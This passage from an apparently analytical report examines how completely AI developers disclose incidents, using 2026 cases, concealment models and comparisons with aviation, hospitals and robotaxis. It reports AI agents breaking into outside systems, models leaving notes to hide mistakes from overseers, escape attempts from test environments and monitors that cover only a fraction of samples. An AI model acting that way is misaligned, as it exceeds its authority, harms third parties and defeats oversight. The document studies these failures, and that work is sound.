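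Public opinion may also move in the opposite direction from the one the formula assumes. In the model, repression lowers the public's opinion of activists, but news that a chatbot has harmed a child seems more likely to raise people's opinion of those who had warned about it. Suppose all 100 projects are risky, 28 harms become public, and the belief that the critics are right rises from 60% to 65%. The formula then gives 103.5 harms from 100 projects. Titova and colleagues attribute impossible values in their Russian estimates to noise, but for AI developers such values could be the normal result.

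The formula further assumes that the regime itself reveals most of what becomes public. It can survive some leaks, up to a limit that Titova and colleagues derive:

highest tolerable leak probability = [(1 − *H*)/*H*] × [κ/(1 − κ)].

Here *H* is the probability that concealment costs less than a concession to bad activists, and κ is how often the regime openly represses good activists compared with bad ones. If *H* is 0.8 and κ is 0.5, the formula works as long as no more than a quarter of concealed acts leak. Victims, journalists and researchers reveal many AI incidents, but nobody knows what share of the hidden ones they find. The derivation also requires acts against good and bad activists to leak equally often, but outsiders are much more likely to find some kinds of AI harm than others.

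Finally, a regime knows whom it has repressed, but developers often don't know what their systems have done. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) apply "dark figure", the criminologists' term for crime that never enters the records, to the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026. They note that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two cases OpenAI reported. If harm goes unnoticed, the formula can at best give total harm, and subtracting the reported harm would make all the rest look concealed. In the last row of the previous table, researchers would accuse the developer of hiding 78 harms when it knew of only six.

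### Data that would make recovery possible

Some of these assumptions could be replaced with measurements.

| Assumption in the repression model | For AI developers | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know γ or can cancel it | Fails | Count risky projects, using tests with known error rates |
| Quiet periods reflect fear | Fails | None |
| The public sees every concession | Fails for prevention | Keep logs of near misses and let outsiders check them |
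| The actor knows what it has done | Often fails | Sample the developer's logs at random |
| The actor hides both kinds of case equally often | Doubtful | Compare hidden and disclosed incidents in an audit |
| Publicity lowers opinion of the challengers | Doubtful | Survey people before and after incidents |
| Few concealed acts leak | Unknown | Record who first made each incident public |

A direct count of prevented harms, equivalent to counting a regime's concessions, is the most promising replacement for public opinion. A developer with 100 risky projects and 51 prevented harms must have caused 49 harms, whatever the penalty or the cost of concealment. If it reported 28, the other 21 are either hidden or undetected.

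*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes data that could supply these numbers. It separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure does harm. Measuring the probability of failure requires tests before release, or monitoring that also logs failures people caught before the system acted on them. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting such near misses, but reporting is less standardised in healthcare AI and content moderation. The paper recommends getting audit data directly from the organisations that use the systems instead of relying on public databases alone.

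Lemieux and Abouzeid likewise argue that a good reporting system would count the cases that developers contained as well as the failures. They point to the UK AI Security Institute's report on its own tests, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Knowing the total number of runs lets readers calculate a rate, but no comparable total exists for ordinary use.

A secretive developer could also use a log of near misses to mislead researchers. For example, the developer that can easily conceal harms prevents 37.5 of them and hides 52.5. If it logged half of its hidden harms as near misses, it would appear to have prevented about 64, and researchers would estimate 36 harms instead of 62.5. An auditor would therefore have to check a sample of the near misses to see whether anyone was hurt.

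Confidential records could show directly which findings laboratories withhold from the public, without exposing everything to rivals. Ding proposes comparing the warnings that laboratories publish with compulsory evaluation logs held by an oversight body or an independent evaluator. In Ding's example, 20% of projects produce dangerous findings, and laboratories publish warnings about 4.2% of projects. An overseer with all the logs could see that laboratories had withheld findings from another 15.8%, which nobody could calculate from the published warnings alone.

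Researchers could also compare periods of voluntary and compulsory reporting, as long as the rules changed for reasons unrelated to technical progress. Ding warns that compulsory reporting may change which evaluations laboratories run. If a laboratory stops looking for dangerous capabilities because it would have to report them, its logs will be complete but contain fewer findings.

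## How much of the record developers controlled in 2026

An audit of developers' logs would show which incidents they know about but have not disclosed. Without one, the best evidence comes from incidents that became public, because we can often establish when the developer learned of them and who disclosed them. If the developer knew about an incident long before the public did, its choices shaped the record. If it found out only shortly before, its ignorance better explains the delay. If a victim or a newspaper disclosed the incident first, the developer had less control than its silence might suggest.

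Many such cases occurred in 2026, most involving AI agents that overstepped their instructions during training or testing. Developers largely decided whether to publish them. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that none of these cases had clearly met the reporting thresholds in American state laws.

### Nine cases

Dates in the table are from 2026 unless it gives another year, and those for the Medicare portal are in Australian time.

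| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 10–12 July | Warning signs in late May; link to the breach on 20 July | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | The Australian government, after an email from OpenAI |
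| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal*, then Google |
| Six incidents at OpenAI | From October 2025 | Mostly not stated | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three evaluation incidents | Before late July | Late July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth evaluation incident | January | August | By 9 September | Anthropic |
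| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Not stated | October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | October | Anthropic |
| Agents probe public data sites | From 6 March | Not known | By the end of September | Transluce, an independent laboratory |

OpenAI's quick disclosure in the first row is weak evidence of what it would have done with a breach that nobody else had noticed. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and said so the next day. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach, without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI could therefore conceal only its own part in the event, and an investigation by Hugging Face might have exposed that too.

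The same row shows how hard it can be to say when a company "knew". A team inside OpenAI saw problematic behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the breach, and raised it without getting an adequate response, but the company had not yet worked out what its agents were doing.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending breached the Medicare portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past training and test runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The government told the public on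 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

The public therefore learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI didn't know about it. For at least 29 more, OpenAI knew and hadn't told the agency. For the last 14, the agency had the email but the public had heard nothing. Ignorance accounts for more than half of the gap, OpenAI's choices for about 30%, and the government for the rest. (The first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum, because OpenAI may have found the breach some days before 12 August.)

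According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI says it stayed silent for a month because it wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is plausible, since an early notice might have been wrong about which systems the agent had reached. But a company that feared bad publicity would also have waited, and the dates don't show which motive mattered more. Bot Mutiny also relays a *Guardian* report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and that Altman didn't mention the breach. The meeting alone doesn't show that Altman knew about the breach.

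OpenAI added to the delay by writing to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency took until 15 September to confirm that the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent its notice. By then the government also had an interest in the timing. Information Age describes staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

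OpenAI also strongly influenced how big the incident seemed. The first public account concerned one portal. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June and named four agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Services Australia had learned of the breach of its own portal only from OpenAI's email. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't correct the developer's account of its extent.

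### One testing firm, four developers

The Gemini case allows a rare comparison because several developers received similar news at about the same time. The firm Irregular had been running security tests for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and models from all four had entered real systems. Irregular says that the breaches the four companies disclosed all came from the same issue and that it notified the relevant developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

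Anthropic published its first three incidents on 30 July. By the end of August, journalists had linked Irregular to incidents at OpenAI and Meta as well. Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). By then, Google had known about the intrusions for about seven weeks without disclosing them publicly.

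According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt that the intrusions did not require public disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge, says this was because Google didn't regard the episode as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Google called the intrusions a case of "mistaken identity" and stressed that the model had stopped each time. But it did contact the affected companies, Sabin reports.

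Google may have had less to report. The most serious of Anthropic's incidents affected 15 outside systems, whereas Gemini stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies. But in the models of voluntary disclosure described earlier, a firm publishes its mildest news first and withholds the worst, and here the developer with the apparently milder case disclosed last. Google may have expected a headline about its AI hacking three companies to be just as damaging however mild the details were. Or it may have used a definition under which it had nothing to disclose. The second possibility is a problem for anyone counting incidents, because a developer can keep an event out of the record by miscategorising it in good faith.

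The *Journal*'s role supports the view that reporters' attention matters too. The three other companies' disclosures probably made it easier to ask the right question, since anyone who knew that Google used the same testing firm had reason to wonder about its silence. Several people outside Google also knew what had happened, including staff at Irregular and eventually at the affected companies. An incident is harder to keep secret when so many outsiders know about it, and many incidents have no such witnesses.

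The same events can enter the record as different numbers of incidents, depending on what companies announce. Constantin argues that what looked like separate breakouts at four companies was largely one problem at one supplier. An editor who followed the announcements would enter at least four incidents. If Google had stayed silent, there would have been three, and if Irregular had published a single account covering everything, there might have been one.

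### Deciding whether to look

Much of the delay in the table seems to reflect ignorance more than choice, because it came before the developer knew anything, though developers also choose how hard to look. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed what it described as billions of past runs after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic started its own search because of OpenAI's disclosure in July. At least three rows of the table therefore trace back to one breach that the victim noticed. Even that detection was shaky, since Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Hugging Face's security software connected the first signals of the attack but rated the alert too low to call out the staff on duty.

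If Hugging Face had missed the breach, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have searched their old records, and the Medicare breach could still be unknown to everyone. A database would then list fewer incidents for the first half of 2026, even though nobody had hidden any.

OpenAI's six incidents illustrate the same problem. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the earliest occurred in October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to a public website without asking the user. OpenAI published it about eleven months later, in September 2026. The company said it had previously lacked sufficient controls to catch such behaviour, which implies that ignorance explains part of the delay. It didn't say when it discovered each incident, so we can't tell how much.

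In one of the six, models in training left notes telling later instances of themselves to hide mistakes, and a monitor that covered a fifth of the training samples caught this six weeks later. Partial monitoring is more likely to catch behaviour that recurs. If the monitor covers a random 20% of samples and detects every case in them, it has an 80% chance of missing something that happens once and about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of completely missing something that happens in ten separate samples. Rare events would therefore be under-represented in what OpenAI could disclose, even if it disclosed everything it found.

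Anthropic's false police tip has a clearer timeline. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in July a model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a crime that hadn't happened. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the incident, most of which passed before Anthropic noticed it. Someone who knew only the first and last dates could easily have accused Anthropic of withholding the news.

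The visa applications are harder to judge. A model that was meant to complete a practice version of a US visa application instead submitted it on the real website 20 times, in May and again in August. Hoefer notes that the applications were incomplete, that the government processed none of them, and that Anthropic reported the episode itself. The second batch came three months after the first, which suggests that Anthropic hadn't noticed the first, since it would presumably have fixed the test if it had. But it could also have tried a fix that failed.

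Transluce's findings are valuable because they came from outside the AI developers. The laboratory studied records held by a public website-scanning service and found three occasions between 25 May and 21 June when agents probed public data providers for weaknesses. None of the attempts succeeded, so this report counts them as near misses. Transluce tied two of them to OpenAI's agents and traced the same pattern back to 6 March, more than two months before the warning signs that OpenAI's own team noticed. It couldn't establish what OpenAI knew at the time.

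One of the three targets was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age reported that the agent that breached the Medicare portal had first tried and failed to get data from the same institute. The two accounts may describe the same session. If so, one event appears independently in an outside record and a developer's own review, the kind of overlap that capture-recapture requires. A single possible match is far too little for an estimate, but systematically comparing public web records with developers' disclosures might turn up more matches.

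### Tens of thousands of episodes

Mills (2026) reported a much larger number on 26 September in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Citing unnamed sources, Mills wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which leading models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many had not yet become public, and the sources thought the total could grow much further.

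The report's caveats rule out treating its total as evidence of an enormous concealed remainder. Some of the episodes came from stress tests, and the total includes failed attempts. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm, so most were not incidents under the definition used here. The companies were also still investigating the episodes, and investigation can lead to many cases being reclassified. In Anthropic's wider search of its test transcripts, for example, millions of flagged cases yielded four incidents.

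Given the amount of testing, we should also expect large numbers of episodes. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, two million runs would produce 30,000 attempts. Anthropic had published the percentage in the model's system card, so a reader could learn how often the behaviour occurred without hearing about any particular case. Incident databases record individual events, so this kind of disclosure adds nothing to their totals.

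Only the companies hold the records needed to calculate what share of the 20,000 episodes in the report harmed somebody. If only one in a hundred had, there would be 200 incidents, far more than the table above contains. Mills doesn't give the share, and it could be much smaller. Developers also set the severity threshold, control the pace of the investigations and decide whether to publish.

### Evidence that others write the record

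Company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggest the opposite. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues checked, the companies that had built or used the AI systems reported only the 33 mentioned earlier, or 1.7%. Of these, 27 appeared in the short notices that companies file between regular reports, and six in the regular reports. All 1,901 were in the public databases, whether or not the companies had reported them. If companies supply so little of the record, their reluctance to report incidents can't determine what it contains.

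In an earlier study, Chincholikar and Chawla looked for incidents in SEC filings and found a disclosure specific to the incident for 4 of 307 (1.3%). Allmendinger and colleagues cite this rate as consistent with their own.

Neither study was designed to count blog posts, system cards or statements to reporters, so neither percentage measures how often companies reveal incidents through any channel. None of the disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI in the table above would count. Both companies were private, and Allmendinger and colleagues covered only companies registered with the SEC, which excluded 6,771 of their 9,001 incidents. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

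The sample matters even more, because it contained only incidents that somebody had already made public. Developers could have supplied a small share of those and still controlled whether all the others entered the record. Suppose victims or reporters make 1,000 incidents public, and another 1,000 leave traces only in developers' logs. If developers publish 20 of the incidents in their logs, they will have supplied 2% of the 1,020 on record. The other 980 will be missing because developers overlooked them or kept quiet.

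In Lemieux and Abouzeid's sample, by contrast, the developer's own account is the main source for eleven of sixteen entries on misbehaving AI systems, some of which come from simulations. They excluded incidents known only from press coverage and any in which a person had misused the AI, which partly explains the high share. The kind of event also matters, because usually only the developer has the log when an agent misbehaves during training, whereas a customer misled by a chatbot has the conversation and can take it to a newspaper.

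How much of the record developers control depends on the kind of harm. Journalists, victims and courts supply most of the record of harm to the public from products in use, but developers supply most of the record of what agents do inside their own training and tests. Outsiders learn of the rest when an agent reaches someone else's system and the owner notices.

Companies also disclose some types of risk far more often than others. The filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied mentioned the relevant type of risk, though seldom the incident itself, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large. This may be because companies with long lists of risks are bound to mention system failures somewhere. To check this, the researchers looked at the risks companies had disclosed before each incident, then shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same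 year, a thousand times. After shuffling, the earlier disclosures matched 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. The real figures were 62% and 1%, so chance can't explain why companies so rarely disclosed the risk of social harms.

Companies have become more forthcoming in their filings about types of risk. The share of incidents whose type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The incidents themselves are still hard to find in the filings. In 845 cases the company disclosed the relevant risk both before and after the incident. It left the passage unchanged in 378 of these, and in another 368 it changed the wording without adding anything about that type of risk. After one incident, Meta added AI agents to its list of risks but didn't acknowledge that the risk had already materialised.

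The voluntary disclosures of 2026 have a similar slant. Every case in the table concerns a system that did something its developer hadn't intended, and none concerns how a chatbot's replies affected the people who read them. Companies seem more willing to discuss unintended behavior than harm from a product that worked as designed. Anyone who relied on these disclosures to judge where AI does harm would think mostly of agents in test environments.

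### Concealed, delayed or undetected

If a developer knows about an incident and hasn't published it, the incident is delayed if the developer means to publish it later and concealed if it doesn't. Outsiders can't tell the two apart while the incident remains unpublicized, and both count as part of the concealed remainder until then. The only evidence for distinguishing them is how the incident becomes public and what the developer then says about its intentions. The next table sorts the cases on that basis.

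| Case | Developer unaware | Developer aware, public not | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Until 20 July, apart from warning signs | One day for OpenAI's part | Undetected, then prompt |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 43 days | Undetected, then delayed |
| Gemini's three intrusions | About two to three months | About seven weeks | Undetected, then concealed |
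| Anthropic's first three incidents | Until late July | Nine days at most | Undetected, then prompt |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Six to eight months | Less than six weeks | Mainly undetected |
| False police tip | About two months | About two weeks | Mainly undetected |
| Visa applications | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| OpenAI's six incidents | Mostly not stated | Mostly not stated | Unclear |
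| Probes of data sites | Not known | Not known | Unclear |

Only the Gemini case fits concealment well, because Google said it had seen no need to tell the public. The Medicare case is closer to delay. OpenAI told the agency unprompted but took a month to do so, and the government then controlled the announcement for two more weeks.

Undetected incidents are the most common in the table, but this may reflect how the cases came to light. A company that finds an old incident during a search it has announced has good reason to publish quickly and explain that it has only just found out, but one that has known for a year has more reason to keep quiet. Developers also supplied most of the dates on which they say they learned of the incidents. In the Medicare case, the documents tabled in parliament show what OpenAI told the government, but they don't independently establish when its staff first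 saw the breach.

How complete the record looks depends heavily on the date. On 1 September, the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's first three incidents were public. The Medicare portal and the Gemini intrusions were not, though OpenAI and Google had known about them for weeks, and Anthropic had yet to notice the false police tip. All of these were public by the middle of October.

Counts for recent months are therefore always too low. An incident that took as long to emerge as the Medicare breach would still be secret in early December 2026 if it had happened in September or later. Researchers can correct for this delay if they know how long incidents usually take to become public. If half do so within three months, ten September incidents reported by early December imply about twenty in total. This correction assumes that every incident eventually becomes public, as every one in the table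 did. An incident that a developer has kept secret can't appear in the table, so we can't tell from these nine cases whether Google's silence was rare or one of hundreds.

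## What other fields found when hidden harm came to light

The nine AI cases of 2026 can't show whether reported counts rise and fall with harm, because nobody has a second measure of the harm to compare the counts with. Some older fields have one. An airline might leave a near-collision out of its reports, but a crash that kills two hundred people becomes known whatever the airline wants. Researchers can use such an outcome as an anchor, a fixed point for checking counts that depend on someone's willingness to report. Where no such outcome exists, an audit or a later leak has sometimes served as the anchor instead.

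### Deaths as a yardstick

In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration compared airlines by their accidents and incidents without saying which had killed anyone. The usual reason for doing this is that luck helps to decide whether a mishap is fatal, so the many minor events should reveal as much about safety as the few deadly ones, and with less statistical noise. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested that idea in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). For each major American airline, they calculated the risk of death for a passenger who picks a flight at random:

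death risk = (share of passengers killed, added up over all flights) / number of flights.

A crash that kills everyone on board adds 1 to the numerator, and a crash that kills a fifth of the people on board adds 0.2. Barnett and Wang then correlated this risk with each airline's rate of nonfatal events from January 1990 to March 1996.

| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
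| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

If minor events were a good guide to deadly ones, these correlations would be positive. The trend over time was just as misleading. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, the rate at which the major domestic airlines reported mishaps of either kind doubled, while a passenger's risk of death fell by two-thirds.

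However, the differences between airlines may be mostly luck. The country's seven long-established national airlines had only 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the others, but Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% chance of a disparity that large even if all seven were equally safe. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. A measure this noisy can't correlate strongly with anything. If the comparison covered ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be statistically significant.

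Concealment is also unlikely to explain the pattern in the table. Airlines can hide a minor incident much more easily than a serious accident, so concealment should make the first correlation the most negative, but it is the least negative. Better odds of surviving a crash may partly explain the pattern, because they turn some fatal accidents into nonfatal ones. This lowers the death risk and raises the number of nonfatal accidents even if every airline reports everything.

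Hospitals have many more deaths than airlines, so luck matters less. Staff in England's National Health Service report patient safety incidents, including near misses, to a national database, and regulators have used hospitals' reporting rates to judge their safety. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), Howell, Burns and colleagues compared reports per 100 admissions in 2011 with a mortality index, which is a hospital's deaths (up to 30 days after discharge) divided by the number expected from its patients' ages and illnesses. The correlation across roughly 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals, was −0.01. With that many trusts, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.17 to 0.15, so any real link is weak.

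In an earlier study, Hutchinson and colleagues also found no link between high reporting rates and poor outcomes, which they attributed to the small number of reports. That explanation now looks weak, because the link is still missing even though acute hospitals sent in 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005 and more than a million in 2013 alone.

The reporting rate was higher at trusts whose staff said that management encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where they said that management punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). In the same survey, staff also said whether they had seen an incident in the past month, and their answers had no significant correlation with the reporting rate (0.09). Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts, so workplace culture can't fully explain the differences either.

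Narrower counts tracked other measures of harm somewhat better. Reports of deaths rose slightly with the mortality index (0.16, on the edge of significance), and reports of actual harm were more common at trusts that faced more negligence claims. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may report a harm when they expect the patient to sue, in which case the link with claims partly reflects fear of being sued. They also state in their summary that hospitals with more reports of all kinds faced fewer claims, but their regression doesn't support this (p = 0.49).

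The mortality index is a weaker benchmark than it looks. A hospital can't hide a death, but most people who die in hospital die of the condition that brought them there. Howell and colleagues cite a study that found only a weak association between the index and the share of deaths that doctors could have avoided. An accurate count of medical errors might therefore fail to correlate with the index.

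### Careful actors and secretive ones

When the organisations with the longest lists of incidents do the least harm, it may be because more harmful organisations hide more of their harm, or because careful ones both prevent more harm and look harder for what remains. Three invented hospitals of the same size show how similar these two situations look from outside.

| Hospital | Incidents | Noticed | Reported | Concealed | Undetected |
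|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Careless | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Secretive | 200 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

The careless and secretive hospitals each have twice as many incidents as the careful one but report a third fewer. A regulator who saw only the reports would investigate the careful hospital and leave the other two alone. The regulator also couldn't tell those two apart, although they need different remedies. An auditor who went through the secretive hospital's files would find 80 more incidents. The careless hospital's files would contain nothing new, so somebody would have to examine the patients or their medical notes to find its unreported incidents.

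Evidence from hospitals suggests that much of the harm missing from reports was never noticed or recognised as harm. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 review of patients' notes, which found that the reporting system identified only about 5% of the errors that harmed patients. A 2012 US government report found that hospital reporting systems recorded 14% of adverse events among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. One reason was that staff didn't know which events counted as harm.

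Lower reporting rates at punitive trusts suggest that fear also keeps staff from reporting incidents. But a nurse who keeps quiet to avoid punishment hides the incident from the hospital's managers as well as from the public. The managers can't conceal an incident they don't know about, even though their own policy led the nurse to stay silent. The same could happen at an AI company where engineers expect to be blamed for the faults they find.

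### What audits and leaks brought out

The Clery Act requires American universities to publish the number of sexual assaults and other crimes reported on their campuses. Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor, tested whether universities count honestly by comparing their figures before, during and after the government's occasional audits. Of 269 universities with at least 10,000 students, the government had audited 31 since 2001, according to the University of Kansas's *Professor* (2015).

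Reported sexual assaults rose by about 44% during the audits and then fell back to roughly their earlier level, even at universities that the government had fined. Reported robberies, burglaries and aggravated assaults did not change significantly (abstract reproduced in PreventConnect, *Clery reporting and prevention?*, 2015). If the true number of sexual assaults stayed the same, universities normally left out about 31% of the cases they would have counted during an audit.

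The audits might have led more students to come forward. Yung thought this unlikely because few students would have known about them. A large news database held only 17 reports on such audits from before 2009, according to Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don't Tell the Full Story*. A harder objection to answer is that audits may tend to follow unusually bad years, since the government can start one in response to a notable event as well as at random. If so, the figures would rise and fall back even at a university that reported honestly. Police figures for the surrounding areas didn't rise, so a general local increase is unlikely, but there could still have been one on campus.

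The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. At Pennsylvania State University, the reported rate rose 14-fold during the investigation that followed revelations about Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach. That case was famous, so students there may well have reported more. The rise could also distort an average over so few universities. If each university's percentage change had equal weight, this rise alone would add 42 percentage points to the average.

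An audit of this kind comes close to measuring the concealed cases, because it covers cases that people had already reported to somebody at the university. It also suggests that concealed cases can be few compared with the others that go unrecorded. Pacific Standard notes that studies have found about one in five women are sexually assaulted during college, while the Clery figures imply about 1%. Raising 1% by 44% gives 1.44%, which closes about a fortieth of the gap. Part of the gap may exist because surveys use broader definitions and include assaults off campus, but most of the missing cases probably never reached the university.

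Companies often have some choice about whether to announce a cyber-attack, and outsiders such as journalists sometimes discover the ones they keep quiet about. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld but outsiders had exposed. They concluded that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones, as models of costly disclosure predict.

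Amir and colleagues measured severity by share price. They found that a company's value fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack it had withheld, compared with 0.7% for an attack it disclosed. If ten companies disclosed an attack and ten others withheld one, all of equal value and with these average losses, the public record would contain half of the attacks but only 16% of the financial damage.

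Three things could exaggerate this contrast. Investors who catch a company hiding an attack may punish it for the deceit as well as the attack. Severe attacks are also easier for outsiders to discover, so the withheld attacks that nobody ever found may be much milder than those in the study. Finally, investors often suspected an attack before the company disclosed it. Amir and colleagues estimated that managers disclose once investors already think an attack 40% likely. If the share price had already fallen in proportion, the 0.7% loss at disclosure was only 60% of the full loss, which would be about 1.2%. That is still only a third of 3.6%, so early suspicion explains little of the difference, but the other two objections are harder to dismiss.

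### Crashes per mile

Among AI systems, self-driving cars have records close to aviation's. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The number of miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis is also public. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers in the same cities.

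Between July 2021 and the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, after researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes. That is 7.4 per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Judged by these rates alone, Waymo's cars look over 80% more dangerous.

But the two counts follow different rules. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact, whereas people never report more than half of their crashes to the police. So the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. Only 64 of the 372 met that standard, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

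That judgement is subjective, and the companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. Across all companies, the data recorded some police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers had judged too minor to report. As a rough check, we can add 16% of Waymo's 308 minor crashes to the 64, which raises its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below that of human drivers. The roads also differed, even though both figures exclude motorways. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

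Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a count suggesting the opposite of the truth, and it doesn't involve concealment by the party with the lower count. Waymo's list of crashes was longer because the law required it to report more of them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the insurers' institute where the researchers work, adds that companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies, because breaking the rule could damage their business. In June 2025 the rule's damage threshold moved closer to the one for human drivers, so reported crashes per mile could fall after that date even if the cars don't improve.

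Deaths should provide a firmer check once driverless cars have covered enough miles. The reports contained no fatal crash of a driverless car, and Teoh and colleagues assumed that none had gone unreported, because the press would have noticed. But at their usual rate, human drivers would have only about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and about a third of the time they would have none by chance. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance, enough for deaths to start to be informative.

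Nobody can repeat the calculation for Waymo's competitors, because Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of crashes involving Cruise, a former rival, serious enough for a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, researchers can't tell whether it had worse crashes or left more of the trivial ones out of its reports.

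In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran over a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the company gave the agency a video that showed what had happened but never corrected the written report. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The concealment would not have affected a simple count of crashes, because the crash was in the database and only its severity was missing.

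Crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, show that a death can be public while AI's role in it stays hidden. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving these systems in July 2026. Four were fatal, and the public had never connected them with either system. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three further deaths and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. A system that was switched on didn't necessarily cause the crash, and the record number of crashes may partly reflect more driving.

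### Which AI harms have an anchor

None of these fields provides a test of the repression model's strongest claim, that total harm rises when concealment gets easier. A test would need an anchor and a measure of how hard concealment was each year. Brazil's records of killings and banned books had neither a common unit of harm nor such a measure. Researchers can still use the other fields as a guide to where they could check AI incident counts against more reliable evidence.

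| AI harm | Possible anchor | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car crashes | Deaths, police records | Mileage, except for Waymo |
| Crashes with driver assistance on | Deaths | A public link to the software |
| Agents that break into outside systems | The victim's own logs | A victim that notices |
| Suicides after chatbot conversations | Death records | The conversations |
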